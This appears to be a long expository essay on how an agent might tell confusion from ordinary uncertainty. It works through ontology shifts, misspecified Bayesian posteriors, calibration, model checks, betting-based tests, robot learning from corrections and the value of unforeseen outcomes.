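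Natural latents don't always exist, either. A looser kind, the *stochastic* natural latent, is easier to find in data. Each of the two parts of the observations must carry as much information about the latent as both together, but need not determine it. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that wherever a good latent of the looser kind exists, a good one of the strict kind does too, but the proof had a flaw. About a year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, supplied a correct proof, found with the help of language models and checked by computer in the language Lean.

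In the new proof, the strict latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. Later work has cut the factor to 96, which is still too large for many uses. If the looser latent has an error of 0.01 bits, the bound for the strict one is 0.96 bits, nearly enough to lose the answer to a yes-or-no question. The actual error may be far smaller, because numerical tests suggested that the true factor is around 2.

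### Whether a clear language would remove confusion

These methods try to get an agent from one set of clear concepts to another. A more radical position is that thinking does not end in clear concepts. Kaarel Hänni argues in the note *confusion isn't going away* that a project to move all confusion into "probabilities on some hypothetical clear language" can't succeed.

The obvious way to carry out the project is to assign probabilities to precise meanings. Suppose seven of the dozen machines are down. The agent might give 30% to the reading "at least one machine is down", 50% to "most machines are down" and 20% to "all machines are down". The first two are true, so it would report an 80% probability that the server is down. That number describes indecision about how to use a word. Everyone already knows which machines are down, so no observation could change the 80% to 100% or 0% unless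 somebody had a particular meaning in mind.

Hänni argues that looseness in concepts is useful. People put concepts to new uses, as they do with tools or code, and a concept that can take on new meanings can do jobs its first users never thought of. For example, the company's staff kept saying "the server" after one machine became twelve. Hänni expects that if a mind built to allow only one official kind of confusion got very far, it would reproduce the other kinds inside its official structure.

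Hänni also expects confusion to last because interests grow with understanding, and people are drawn to what they haven't yet worked out. Hänni pictures understanding as a blob expanding in a space with very many dimensions, where most of the blob's points are always near its surface. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains about 14% of its volume in three dimensions and more than 99% in a hundred. Any particular point eventually ends up deep inside, so people do become less confused about any given thing. Hänni offers this mostly as a way of stating the question.

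The note accepts that probabilities for fairly clear statements are real and useful, as in prediction markets, and that a failed attempt to build a clear language could still lead to new ways of thinking. It qualifies the important step with "probably", and it doesn't show that writing out all the uses of a loose concept would lose anything useful. The case for the view is strongest where nobody can list those uses in advance, but being unable to list them is another form of unawareness.

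Some writers go further and suggest that humanity may lack the right basic categories for making sense of the universe, which is called *ontological cluelessness*. In the strongest version, even "knowledge" and "concept" may be the wrong categories. This version is hard to assess, because anyone who gives it a probability of, say, 30% is relying on the concept of probability, which might also be wrong. It is also hard to believe that all our concepts are mistaken, since people and neural networks keep arriving at the number five, and a better theory of the universe is unlikely to change what 5 + 2 is.

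### Agency as a disputed case

Researchers in agent foundations, a mathematical branch of AI safety, often say that "we are confused about agency", usually as a reason to delay advanced AI until certain mathematical work is done. The 2026 post *"We are confused about agency"* argues that "confused" is the wrong word. The post uses it to mean that we lack even the concepts needed to begin discussing agency. Its author thinks that claim is overstated, and is about 65% confident that it is false.

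The author argues that statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and several other fields already describe agents, and that they share powerful concepts such as probability. Agency is compared to biological life, which has general principles such as evolution, hard limits set by thermodynamics, and a great variety of mechanisms. A subject like that can be intricate even when people already have the concepts to understand it. Still, the author accepts that some narrower matters are confusing, such as what it would mean for one system to reliably let another correct it.

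One commenter replies that the post misreads the slogan. In this commenter's view, researchers have a paradigm, expected utility maximization, and its anomalies suggest that a better one exists, much as physicists before Einstein had working equations for space and time but were still confused about both. The author answers that physics is a special case and that there may be no elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter objects that a theory of limited agents should at least approach the ideal theory as the limits are lifted. That is a reasonable demand on any proposed theory, but, as the author points out, it doesn't show that an elegant one exists.

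A second reply uses the comparison with life against the author. After Linnaeus classified species, a biologist could have said that the field now had its concepts. Darwin's theory later made that knowledge look meager, and even in 1900 biologists knew nothing of the networks through which genes regulate one another. The author responds that the theory of agency is more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800, but admits some doubt about the history.

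This reply matters beyond agency because it concerns what counts as evidence. If concepts organize a field well, that is evidence that they suit the questions people have been asking, but they can still fail on the next question, and the people who use them may have no sign of it. The agent in (d) had every reason to trust its concept of "the server", which had worked while there was only one machine.

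Another commenter explains what "confused" means to someone who wants to build things. A nuclear engineer can predict how much energy a plant will produce and how it might fail, but nobody can yet make comparable predictions about an artificial agent. The author doesn't dispute this, and says elsewhere in the thread that "we are confused about AI alignment" would be both true and more useful. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to depend on which questions people use the concepts to answer, just as "the server" works well enough for a budget but is useless for diagnosing the outage.

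### Treating a change of concepts as a change of hypothesis

A Bayesian can reply that none of this needs a new kind of mental state. The agent could keep both ontologies as rival hypotheses and use evidence to choose between them. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* thinks people already do this when they have two incompatible theories of a system, keeping both sets of concepts and trying to find out which one fits rather than blending them into an average set.

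For version (d), the agent could begin with 99% on "there is one server" and 1% on "there is a pool of machines". It then learns from the logs that some logins succeeded during the outage. A mixture of successes and failures might have a probability of 0.1% if there is one server and 50% if there is a pool. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a pool to about 83%. The agent has changed its concepts by ordinary updating, and defenders of the refinement view could add that an agent without the pool hypothesis might form it by splitting the hypothesis "other".

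This works well for prediction, and it shows that probability can sometimes handle a change of ontology. But the agent's original question, "Why did the server fail?", now has an answer only if the server exists. The agent's earlier probabilities of 60% for the disk and 40% for the network assumed that it did. The agent can now give about 10% to a disk fault in the server, about 7% to a network fault, and the remaining 83% to there being no such server. A report that gave only the first two numbers, or scaled them back up to 60% and 40%, would leave out the most useful thing the agent had learned, which is that the server probably doesn't exist.

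The agent's goal also needs separate work. If its utility function mentions only "the server" and gives every state of the pool the same value, the 83% has no effect on its decisions, as with the diamond maximizer. The agent would keep choosing repairs for a single machine that it thinks probably doesn't exist. De Blanc suggests that designers could avoid this by translating the goal into every ontology on the agent's list before switching the agent on. That works for the ontologies they thought of, if they have a good translation method.

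Updating can also hide that something unusual has happened. When AIXI moves from programs that imitate classical physics to programs that imitate quantum physics, it shifts weight among programs, as it does after every observation. Nothing in its calculation marks this shift as one that might have made its goals meaningless. Where the ontologies are few and labelled, a designer could have the agent raise an alarm when probability moves from one to another, but the programs in AIXI's sum have no such labels.

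The two hypotheses could compete only because both made predictions about logins. Every method of bridging ontologies holds some shared element like this fixed. De Blanc fixes the agent's sensors and actions, and Wentworth and Lorell fix the observations that Alice and Bob share. For an agent that reads logs, the literal text is the safest thing to hold fixed, since even "a login failed" may be a summary written by a program that assumed there was only one server.

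## Whether an agent can tell that all its hypotheses are wrong

Someone flips a fair coin 100 times and gets 50 heads. An agent records the flips, but it has only two hypotheses: the coin lands heads 90% of the time, or it lands heads 20% of the time. It starts with even odds. After the 100 flips, the odds in favour of 20% are

$$\frac{0.2^{50}\times 0.8^{50}}{0.9^{50}\times 0.1^{50}} = \left(\frac{0.16}{0.09}\right)^{50} \approx 3\times 10^{12}$$

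or about 3 trillion to 1. The agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true has fallen from one bit to about a hundred-billionth of a bit, so any measure based on disagreement among its hypotheses is close to zero. Yet a coin that lands heads 20% of the time should give about 20 heads in 100 flips, with a standard deviation of 4. Fifty heads is 7.5 standard deviations away. A coin of that kind would give 50 or more heads about twice in 100 billion attempts.

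The agent could work out those last figures without thinking of a fair coin. They give it a sign of confusion from its own observations, which it needs if it has no better-informed colleague and no record of past surprises. But Bayes' rule does not use them. If a careful Bayesian would notice anyway that all its hypotheses are wrong, confusion looks like ordinary uncertainty, whereas if noticing takes a method from outside Bayesian theory, there is more reason to call confusion a separate state.

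### Where a wrong posterior settles

An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it has after updating. In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk studied where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is false, and Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give a general form of the result. Suppose the data *y* really come from a process *q*. The divergence *d*(θ) of a hypothesis θ is the relative entropy per observation between the truth and θ, in bits. It equals the average extra surprise for someone who believes θ instead of the truth. After *n* observations, the posterior is roughly

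$$p(\theta \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \approx p(\theta)\, 2^{-n(d(\theta)-d^*)}$$

where *d*\* is the smallest divergence of any hypothesis the agent has. Nearly all the probability ends up on whatever is closest to the truth by this measure. If the coin is fair, the divergence is 0.32 bits per flip for the 20% hypothesis and 0.74 for the 90% one. Over 100 flips the gap adds up to 41.5 bits, and 2<sup>41.5</sup> is the 3 trillion from before.

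The closest hypothesis can still be a bad one. Here the agent's surprise averages about 1.32 bits per flip, compared with exactly 1 bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin and always gives heads a 50% probability. More flips only make the agent more confident in its hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi point out that misspecification can be anything from harmless to profoundly harmful when estimating the quantity a scientist wants to know. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that the posterior also settles near the least divergent points in models with infinitely many parameters. A richer model may contain a hypothesis closer to the truth, but the agent still gets no warning if it doesn't.

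If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent's only hypotheses are that it lands heads 80% or 20% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 80% by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the odds are about a million to one in favor of one hypothesis. As the flips continue, the agent is at times almost certain of 80% and at other times almost certain of 20%. Someone could tell that something was wrong from a history of its beliefs, but not from its current belief alone.

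### Surprise compared with expected surprise

Arbital's *Strictly confused*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, describes a test that needs only one hypothesis. Data strictly confuse a hypothesis if it predicts them much worse than it should if it were true. The agent works out the hypothesis's actual surprise and compares it with the average surprise to expect under that hypothesis, which is its entropy:

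$$H(h) = -\sum_{d} P(d \mid h)\,\log_2 P(d \mid h)$$

The sum runs over every set of data *d* that the agent might have seen. For the 100 flips, the comparison gives:

| Hypothesis | Expected surprise | Actual surprise | Excess, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% heads | 72 bits | 132 bits | 7.5 |
| 90% heads | 47 bits | 174 bits | 13.3 |
| 50% heads | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 |

The agent has only the hypotheses in the top two rows, and both fail badly. The comparison with entropy is necessary because any exact sequence of 100 flips is very improbable, even under a true hypothesis.

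The test gives the server agent in version (c) no good reason yet to doubt its list of hypotheses. Before the disk check and the network test, the agent's two hypotheses together implied an average surprise of 1.7 bits. Both passed, which gave a surprise of 2.9 bits. If the list were complete, the agent would be at least that surprised about 19% of the time.

The problem is worse for an agent whose only hypothesis is that the coin is fair, because no sequence of flips can strictly confuse it. The hypothesis gives every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, so the agent's surprise is always 100 bits, exactly the amount it should expect. This is true even if the coin lands tails, tails, heads, heads and repeats that pattern to the end.

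Other hypotheses have smaller gaps of the same kind. If every fifth flip is a head, the 20% hypothesis has exactly the expected surprise, 72 bits, because its surprise depends only on the number of heads and not on their order. If all 100 flips are tails, its surprise is only 32 bits, which is five standard deviations too low, but the definition counts only surprise that is too high. A two-sided version would detect the run of tails but not the regular pattern.

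One commenter on the entry prefers the name "unexpected surprise" and calls the test "extra-Bayesian". Bayes' rule uses only the probability of the data the agent saw, but the entropy also depends on data it could have seen and didn't. The commenter doesn't object to this dependence but thinks it "should be owned-up to". That seems right, and the dependence weakens the entry's contrast between its test and classical significance tests. The entry criticizes classical tests for depending on how researchers group outcomes that never happened. As the commenter says, a classical test also picks a measure of surprise and checks whether it is higher than the hypothesis implies.

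### A forecaster that cannot doubt itself

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when they give rain a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that forecasters who obey the laws of probability and update by Bayes' rule must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

Suppose that each day a forecaster names a median for tomorrow's temperature, a value that the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Whatever happened on earlier days, the forecaster gives "above the median" a probability of 50%, and so treats these events as independent flips of a fair coin. If 80 of the first 100 days come out above the median, a consistent forecaster has to call it a fluke, with a probability below one in a billion, and trust the next median as much as the last instead of correcting for the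 bias.

The agent with two coins is in this position. It is certain that the long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 20%, so it gives probability zero to what is actually happening.

Dawid found the theorem disturbing because it requires a forecaster to give probability zero to something that plainly happens to forecasters. He advised treating one's own probabilities like the output of a computer program for medical diagnosis, which people use while it seems to work and change or discard when its predictions clash with the facts. He admitted that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards and that nothing guarantees the new forecasts will be better.

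The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that no finite run of days can prove anything about a long-run limit. A forecaster who had decided in advance how to respond to every possible record would also have no reason to change anything afterwards. This is a fair defence of an ideal forecaster, but a confused agent hasn't anticipated everything, and Kadane himself thought no human could. Dawid had left open whether some prior could incorporate its own track record and so never be miscalibrated, and Oakes (1985) answered that none can.

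Dawid's theorem also covers any selection of days, provided that the forecaster decides whether to include each day before seeing its outcome. Checking such a selection can reveal that the fair-coin hypothesis is wrong even when overall calibration does not. In the repeating pattern, half the flips are heads, so a forecaster who always gives 50% is calibrated overall. But if an agent looks only at the 25 flips that follow two tails, it finds that all of them are heads, which would happen with a fair coin about once in 34 million attempts.

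### Checking a model against simulated data

Gelman and Shalizi build such checks into ordinary statistical work. A statistician fits a model by Bayesian methods, uses the fitted model to simulate many new datasets, and asks whether the real data look like the simulated ones. To put a number on it, the statistician chooses some feature *T* of the data and calculates how often the simulations exceed the real value:

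$$\Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) > T(y) \mid y\big)$$

Here *y*<sup>rep</sup> is a simulated dataset. A value very close to zero or one means the model would rarely produce data like the real data in that respect.

In one of their examples, a model of American elections let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that it didn't. When the researchers let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The larger model failed after the 2008 election, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

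Gelman and Shalizi reject the idea that a catch-all hypothesis makes such checks unnecessary, and hold that people can reject a model before they have a replacement. By 1900, for example, physicists had several results that Newtonian physics could not explain, including an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They could see that something in their physics was wrong before they had relativity or quantum mechanics.

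The choice of *T* matters, as the repeating pattern of two tails and two heads shows. It has 50 heads in 100 flips, the average for a fair coin, and switches between heads and tails 49 times, close to the fair-coin average of 49.5. But its longest run is only 2, which would happen with a fair coin about once in a billion sets of 100 flips. An agent would therefore reject the fair coin if it checked the longest run, but not if it checked only the number of heads and switches. Passing a check is evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed that check if it were wrong. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a check a *severe* test.

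An agent that monitors its own observations also risks false alarms because it checks repeatedly. If it checks after every coin flip and raises an alarm whenever the number of heads is more than two standard deviations from the expected number, it will eventually raise one even if its hypothesis is true. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mistake in science. In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

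### Betting against every hypothesis at once

Ramdas and colleagues recommend a kind of test that stays valid however often the agent looks. An imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against a hypothesis at the odds it implies. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair at best, so the gambler can't expect to make money. The gambler may choose each new bet in the light of earlier results but can never go into debt. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits the chance of getting rich against a true hypothesis. If *K<sub>t</sub>* is the gambler's money after *t* bets,

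$$P\left(K_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

The chance of ever turning £1 into £1,000 is therefore at most one in a thousand, no matter how long the gambler plays or when they stop.

To bet that a coin is fair against the hypothesis that it lands heads 20% of the time, the gambler multiplies the money by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 after a head and by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after a tail. The same 100 flips make some gamblers rich and ruin another:

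| How the gambler bets against the 20% hypothesis | £1 becomes |
|---|---|
| All on a fair coin | £4.9 billion |
| Spread evenly over every rate of heads from 0% to 100% | £610 million |
| All on 90% heads | less than a trillionth of £1 |

The money in the top row grows by 0.32 bits per flip, which is the 20% hypothesis's divergence from the truth. The bottom row shows why the agent can't discover its mistake by comparing its two hypotheses. The middle row matters most because that gambler doesn't need to suspect a fair coin, and hedging reduces its money by a factor of only about eight.

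The agent can test its whole list this way by playing a separate game against each hypothesis and tracking the smallest fortune. Against the hypothesis of 90% heads, the hedged gambler turns £1 into nearly £2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, so the smallest fortune is the £610 million from the other game. If either hypothesis were true, the chance of the smallest fortune ever getting that large would be at most one in 610 million.

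Stopping rules make no difference to the gambler's total. Arbital gives the example of five heads followed by a tail. If the researcher planned to stop at the first tail, a fair coin would take that long only 1 time in 32, which many journals would call significant. If the plan was to flip six times, a fair coin would give at most one tail 7 times in 64, which they would not. Under either plan, a gambler who spreads the money evenly over every rate of heads and bets against a fair coin ends up with £1.52. (Arbital's entry prints 1/30 for the probability this gambler gives the sequence, but the correct figure is 1/42.)

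*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) explains how such a bet can work without a believable alternative. Researchers ran the output of standard random number generators through compression programs such as zip. If a program can record 100 flips in 60 bits, that amounts to a bet against the fair coin that has multiplied its money by 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion. Every bet implies a rival set of probabilities, in this case the set that would make zip's codes efficient. Nobody thinks those probabilities describe how the numbers arose, but zip is good at finding patterns, including repeated ones, which the fair-coin hypothesis treats as no less likely than any other sequence of the same length.

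A hypothesis may be false even if the gambler ends with little money, because the gambler may have bet badly. A gambler who never bets, for example, always ends with £1, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

A defender of ordinary uncertainty can point out that the hedged gambler is much like a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives "some other rate of heads" a probability of one in a million, spread evenly over all rates. After the 100 flips, the catch-all has a probability of about 99.9%. Given the same starting information, the Bayesian and the gambler detect the same problem. But the Bayesian then has to use the evenly spread rates, or zip's implied probabilities, as predictions, while the gambler used them only to win money from a bad hypothesis and can drop them afterwards.

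### Dropping a prior after an improbable event

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) builds a test of this kind into a theory of rational choice. Its updating rule is the one Schipper adapted for growing awareness. The agent updates the prior it trusts most by Bayes' rule, as long as each piece of news had at least a threshold probability under that prior. When news falls below the threshold, the agent returns to its full set of priors, updates its confidence in each by Bayes' rule, and adopts the one it now trusts most.

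Suppose the server agent is 90% confident in a prior that covers only disk and network faults, and 10% confident in one that also covers scheduled events. Its threshold is 5%. Two passed tests had a probability of 13%, which is above the threshold, so the agent updates as usual. If it had instead started by learning that the outage began within seconds of 2 a.m., that observation would have had a probability of only 1.4% under the favoured prior. Assuming a probability of 30% under the broader prior, the agent's confidence in that prior would rise from 10% to about 70%, and the agent would switch to it.

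The rule also covers updating after an event of probability zero, where Bayes' rule is undefined. But Schipper notes that Ortoleva's set of priors never changes. The agent can find out that its favourite prior was wrong and move to another in the set. If all the priors are wrong, it will replace one wrong prior with another without detecting that the whole set has failed.

With a fixed threshold, the result also depends on whether the agent receives its observations all at once or one at a time. If the agent with two coins learns the whole sequence of 100 flips at once, that sequence's probability is far below the 5% threshold, as any exact sequence's would be, even if one of the agent's hypotheses were true. If it learns the flips one at a time, no flip ever has a probability below 10%, so the agent never detects a problem. Comparing actual surprise with expected surprise avoids both mistakes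 but has the blind spots described above.

An agent that switches priors when its models fail a test violates Bayes' rule, so an opponent could in principle offer it bets at different times that together guarantee it a loss. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein, 2012) shows that these guaranteed losses are small if the agent rarely switches, so it can test its models and remain nearly consistent by Bayesian standards.

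### A robot that notices it does not understand

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with seven joints that has a test like this built in. People teach the arm how to carry a cup by guiding it through the movement or by pushing it while it moves. The robot tries to infer what the person cares about. Each hypothesis is a set of weights on a few features of the path, such as the distance from the table, and the person may care about a feature that isn't included.

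Robots of this kind usually assume that people act roughly in line with their preferences:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot \Phi(x)}$$

Here *x* is a path, Φ(*x*) lists its features, and θ gives how strongly the person wants to avoid each feature. β measures how reliably the person picks the paths they prefer. When β is zero they move at random, and when it is very high they choose perfectly. Designers normally fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with θ, and call it *situational confidence*. If every θ fits the person's behaviour only with a low β, that behaviour seems random under all of the robot's hypotheses. The robot can then stop and ask what the person meant, or ignore the input.

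For full demonstrations, the robot used three features: how efficient the path was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from a laptop. It compared 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. Twelve people gave demonstrations.

- **A feature the robot had.** When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with high confidence. Two people came too close to the laptop, so the 12 together gave a most likely β of about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration.
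- **A feature the robot lacked.** When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, the robot spread its probability over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. Putting all 12 demonstrations together made its confidence even lower.
- **A misleading match.** In a version with a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. From those, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
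- **An awkward feature.** When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table immediately, so single demonstrations looked poor, although all 12 together gave the right answer.

Corrections have to work almost in real time, so the robot uses a shortcut. It looks at how a push changed the features it knows about and calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect. Its estimate of β is

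$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where *u* is the actual push, *u*\* the smallest sufficient one, *k* the number of dimensions in which a person can push, and λ the weight the model gives to a person's effort. Suppose a push has a squared size of 10. If the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, the difference is 1. If it has a squared size of 2, the difference is 8 and the estimate is eight times lower. A person who pushes mostly sideways, when pushing straight down would have moved the cup towards the table more easily, probably wanted something other than a lower cup.

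Twelve more people gave single corrections, both to features the robot had and to features it lacked. The estimates were significantly higher for features it had (*p* = 0.0017). Bobu and colleagues used these labelled examples to turn an estimate into a probability that the robot could explain a correction. The robot then scales its learning by that probability, so it learns normally from corrections it can explain and hardly at all from others.

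In the final study, another 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. In two of the tasks it lacked the feature they were correcting. Each person worked with the new method and with a standard robot that treats every push as meaningful:

| Measure | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired behaviour | no significant difference (*p* = 0.9991) | new method better (*p* = 0.001) |
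| Wandering of the learned weights | no significant difference (*p* = 0.16) | new method better (*p* = 0.0025) |

In a questionnaire, people also reported less unwanted learning with the new method (*p* = 0.0046). Their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly between methods. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning something false but still doesn't know what the person wanted.

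Later work tries to supply what is missing. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person teaches the robot a new feature by moving its arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few such movements. In the paper's own method, the person instead moves an object while the robot's path stays the same, so only the object could explain the correction.

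In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks about features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since the person may have neglected them or may not care about them. For example, it might say that it is unsure how to handle the distance to a laptop and request another demonstration. These questions improved learning in simulation and with real users. The method assumes that somebody has already given the robot a list of candidate features, so it can resolve uncertainty about the features on that list but can't discover that one is missing.

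### Bad luck, broken sensors and missing hypotheses

Statisticians disagree about whether evidence against a hypothesis requires an alternative. Chugg and colleagues report that the likelihood school says it does, because evidence always compares two hypotheses, while the school that relies on error rates says it doesn't. In practice, every test above includes some idea of what failure might look like, such as a low β, a missing long run or a pattern zip can compress, though the agent doesn't have to believe in any particular alternative.

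No agent can check for every possible error in its hypotheses at once. If a coin is fair, every sequence of 100 flips is equally likely, so a test that wrongly rejects the fair-coin hypothesis one time in a thousand can reject only one sequence in a thousand. The other 99.9% pass, including sequences with patterns the test's designer didn't think of. A general-purpose test can catch simple or common patterns well, but it has to miss most of the rest.

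Bad luck is the easiest rival explanation to rule out if the agent can get more data. If half the flips keep coming up heads, the distance from the 20% hypothesis grows with the square root of the number of flips, from 3 standard deviations after 16 flips to 7.5 after 100 and 15 after 400. If the early result were a fluke, more flips would bring the average back toward 20%. An agent with a single outage to explain can't repeat it, so it has to find new observations on which its hypotheses make definite predictions.

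A faulty sensor is harder to rule out, because its errors can persist, as a bad model's do. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that a rational reasoner can protect a belief from contrary evidence by blaming an auxiliary assumption, such as the assumption that an instrument works. Suppose the server agent starts with a 5% probability that its diagnostic tool is broken and passes everything. After the two passes, that probability rises to about 29%, so the agent can explain the odd results while still giving the disk fault 79%. Its reasoning is sound, but it attributes the results to a broken tool when the actual cause is a clock change that isn't on its list.

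The agent could test the tool separately by running it on a machine with a known disk fault and another with a known network fault. If the tool reports both faults, the agent no longer has reason to suspect it, and the two passes are puzzling again. The robot has no equivalent check. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β may mean that the robot lacks a feature or that its model of how people choose is wrong. They also warn that a richer set of hypotheses makes it harder to detect that all of them are wrong, because some wrong hypothesis will usually fit any one demonstration. They suggest giving the robot more demonstrations, of more varied kinds.

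In version (d), the mixture of successful and failed logins would show that all the agent's hypotheses are wrong, but only if the log preserves that mixture. If a monitoring program has reduced each minute to "server up" or "server down", no test on the log can recover the evidence.

An experiment could show how much a special test for confusion adds. Researchers would give agents a list of possible causes and a series of cases. In some cases, the true cause would be missing from the list. In others, it would be listed, but a broken sensor or bad luck would obscure it. Some agents would have a catch-all hypothesis with a likelihood fixed in advance, and others would have a betting test. The researchers would adjust both kinds of agent to give the same rate of false alarms, then count how many missing causes each detects and how often each mistakes a broken sensor for a missing cause. The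 missing causes would have to be unlike any used to set up the tests. The robot studies don't meet this condition, because the experimenters knew which features the robot lacked when they labelled its training examples.

If agents of both kinds used the same bet, they should detect missing causes about equally well, because the catch-all's odds rise at the same rate as the gambler's money. Equal performance would count against the claim that detecting confusion requires more than ordinary probability. It would not settle whether anyone can choose a good bet without already knowing roughly what is missing.

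## Whether confusion calls for different choices

An agent that suspects its list of causes is incomplete still has to act. If it should act just as an ordinarily uncertain agent would, the difference between confusion and uncertainty matters little in practice.

A small calculation suggests that it does matter. With 60% on the disk and 40% on the network, the server agent expects 3.4 hours of downtime from its better repair. If an engineer first told it which of the two was at fault, it would expect only 1.6 hours. By its own reckoning, the agent should therefore accept up to 1.8 extra hours of downtime for an answer to "Is it the disk or the network?" It should not accept even a minute for an answer to "What else could it be?", because it is certain that there is nothing else. In version (c), the second question is the one worth asking. (A helpful engineer might answer the first question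 with "neither", but a form with two boxes would not let her.)

### The value of an unforeseen outcome

An agent can value the open question only if it gives some weight to outcomes it cannot describe. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) show how it might do so. They study agents that act on their beliefs about cause and effect and learn from the results, beginning with agents that never doubt their own models.

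One example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before every dawn, believing that the sun will not rise otherwise. The tribe expects 9 units of utility from performing the ritual and none from skipping it. The sun rises each day, as predicted, so the tribe never learns that the ritual is useless. Another example is a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor had expected a utility of −1 and got −5, but unlike the tribe, he received evidence that he could not explain with his model.

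A third agent has two levers and believes that one pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay out 50% of the time. Whichever lever it keeps pulling starts to look like the worse one, so it goes on switching forever. Any single result is possible under its models, so no result forces it to abandon them.

To describe an agent that suspects its models are incomplete, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø add two quantities. The first, ξ(*a*), is the agent's probability that action *a* will lead to something it could not have foreseen. The second, *v*\*, is the value it puts on such a discovery. If *k*(*a*) is the action's expected value according to what the agent already knows, then

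$$\text{Value}(a) = \xi(a)\,v^* + (1-\xi(a))\,k(a)$$

In the full model, *k*(*a*) includes the discounted value of later choices. For a single choice it is just the immediate payoff.

Suppose one action is worth 10 for certain. Another is worth 4 if nothing unforeseen happens, but has a 20% chance of an unforeseen outcome. If the agent values that outcome at *v*\*, the second action is worth 0.2*v*\* + 3.2, and the agent should prefer it only if *v*\* is above 34. If the sure action is worth only 5, *v*\* has to be above 9. The unknown is therefore attractive mainly when the known options are poor. It is less attractive when surprises are less likely, and with a 2% chance of an unforeseen outcome, the two thresholds rise to 304 and 54.

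If *v*\* is negative, the same formula makes the agent cautious. When *v*\* is −20, the second action is worth −0.8. But if every action is equally likely to lead to a surprise, *v*\* doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to each.

That last feature shows a weakness in the formula, which has only one *v*\* for all actions. Suppose the server agent can either wipe the disk and reinstall everything, with a known value of 10, or restart from a copy and keep the disk, with a known value of 8. Each has a 20% chance of an unforeseen outcome. With a single *v*\*, wiping has the higher expected value whatever *v*\* is. But an unforeseen problem would be much worse after a wipe, which destroys the evidence and perhaps the company's data. If the problem has a value of −30 after a wipe and −2 after a restart, the expected value is 2 for wiping and 6 for restarting. An agent needs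 separate values like these to have a reason to delay irreversible steps when it doubts that its list is complete.

Even with separate values, the agent is still maximizing expected utility, with a catch-all outcome added. People who think confusion is ordinary uncertainty can accept this, but they have difficulty explaining where the agent gets the probability and utility of that outcome.

### Where the value could come from

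For the tribe, an outsider can work out *v*\*. Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, performing the ritual subtracts 1, and the tribe discounts the future by 1% a day. Performing the ritual forever is worth 900. If the tribe skipped one morning and the sun rose anyway, it could stop performing the ritual, for a total worth of 1,000. If the tribe's belief is right, skipping one morning and then resuming is worth 891. Skipping is therefore worthwhile if the chance of the sun rising anyway is above about 8%.

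But anyone who can calculate the 1,000 has already considered that the ritual might be useless. If an outcome is truly unforeseen, the agent has nothing to calculate with. Halpern and colleagues call *v*\* the agent's "best guess" but give no method for making it.

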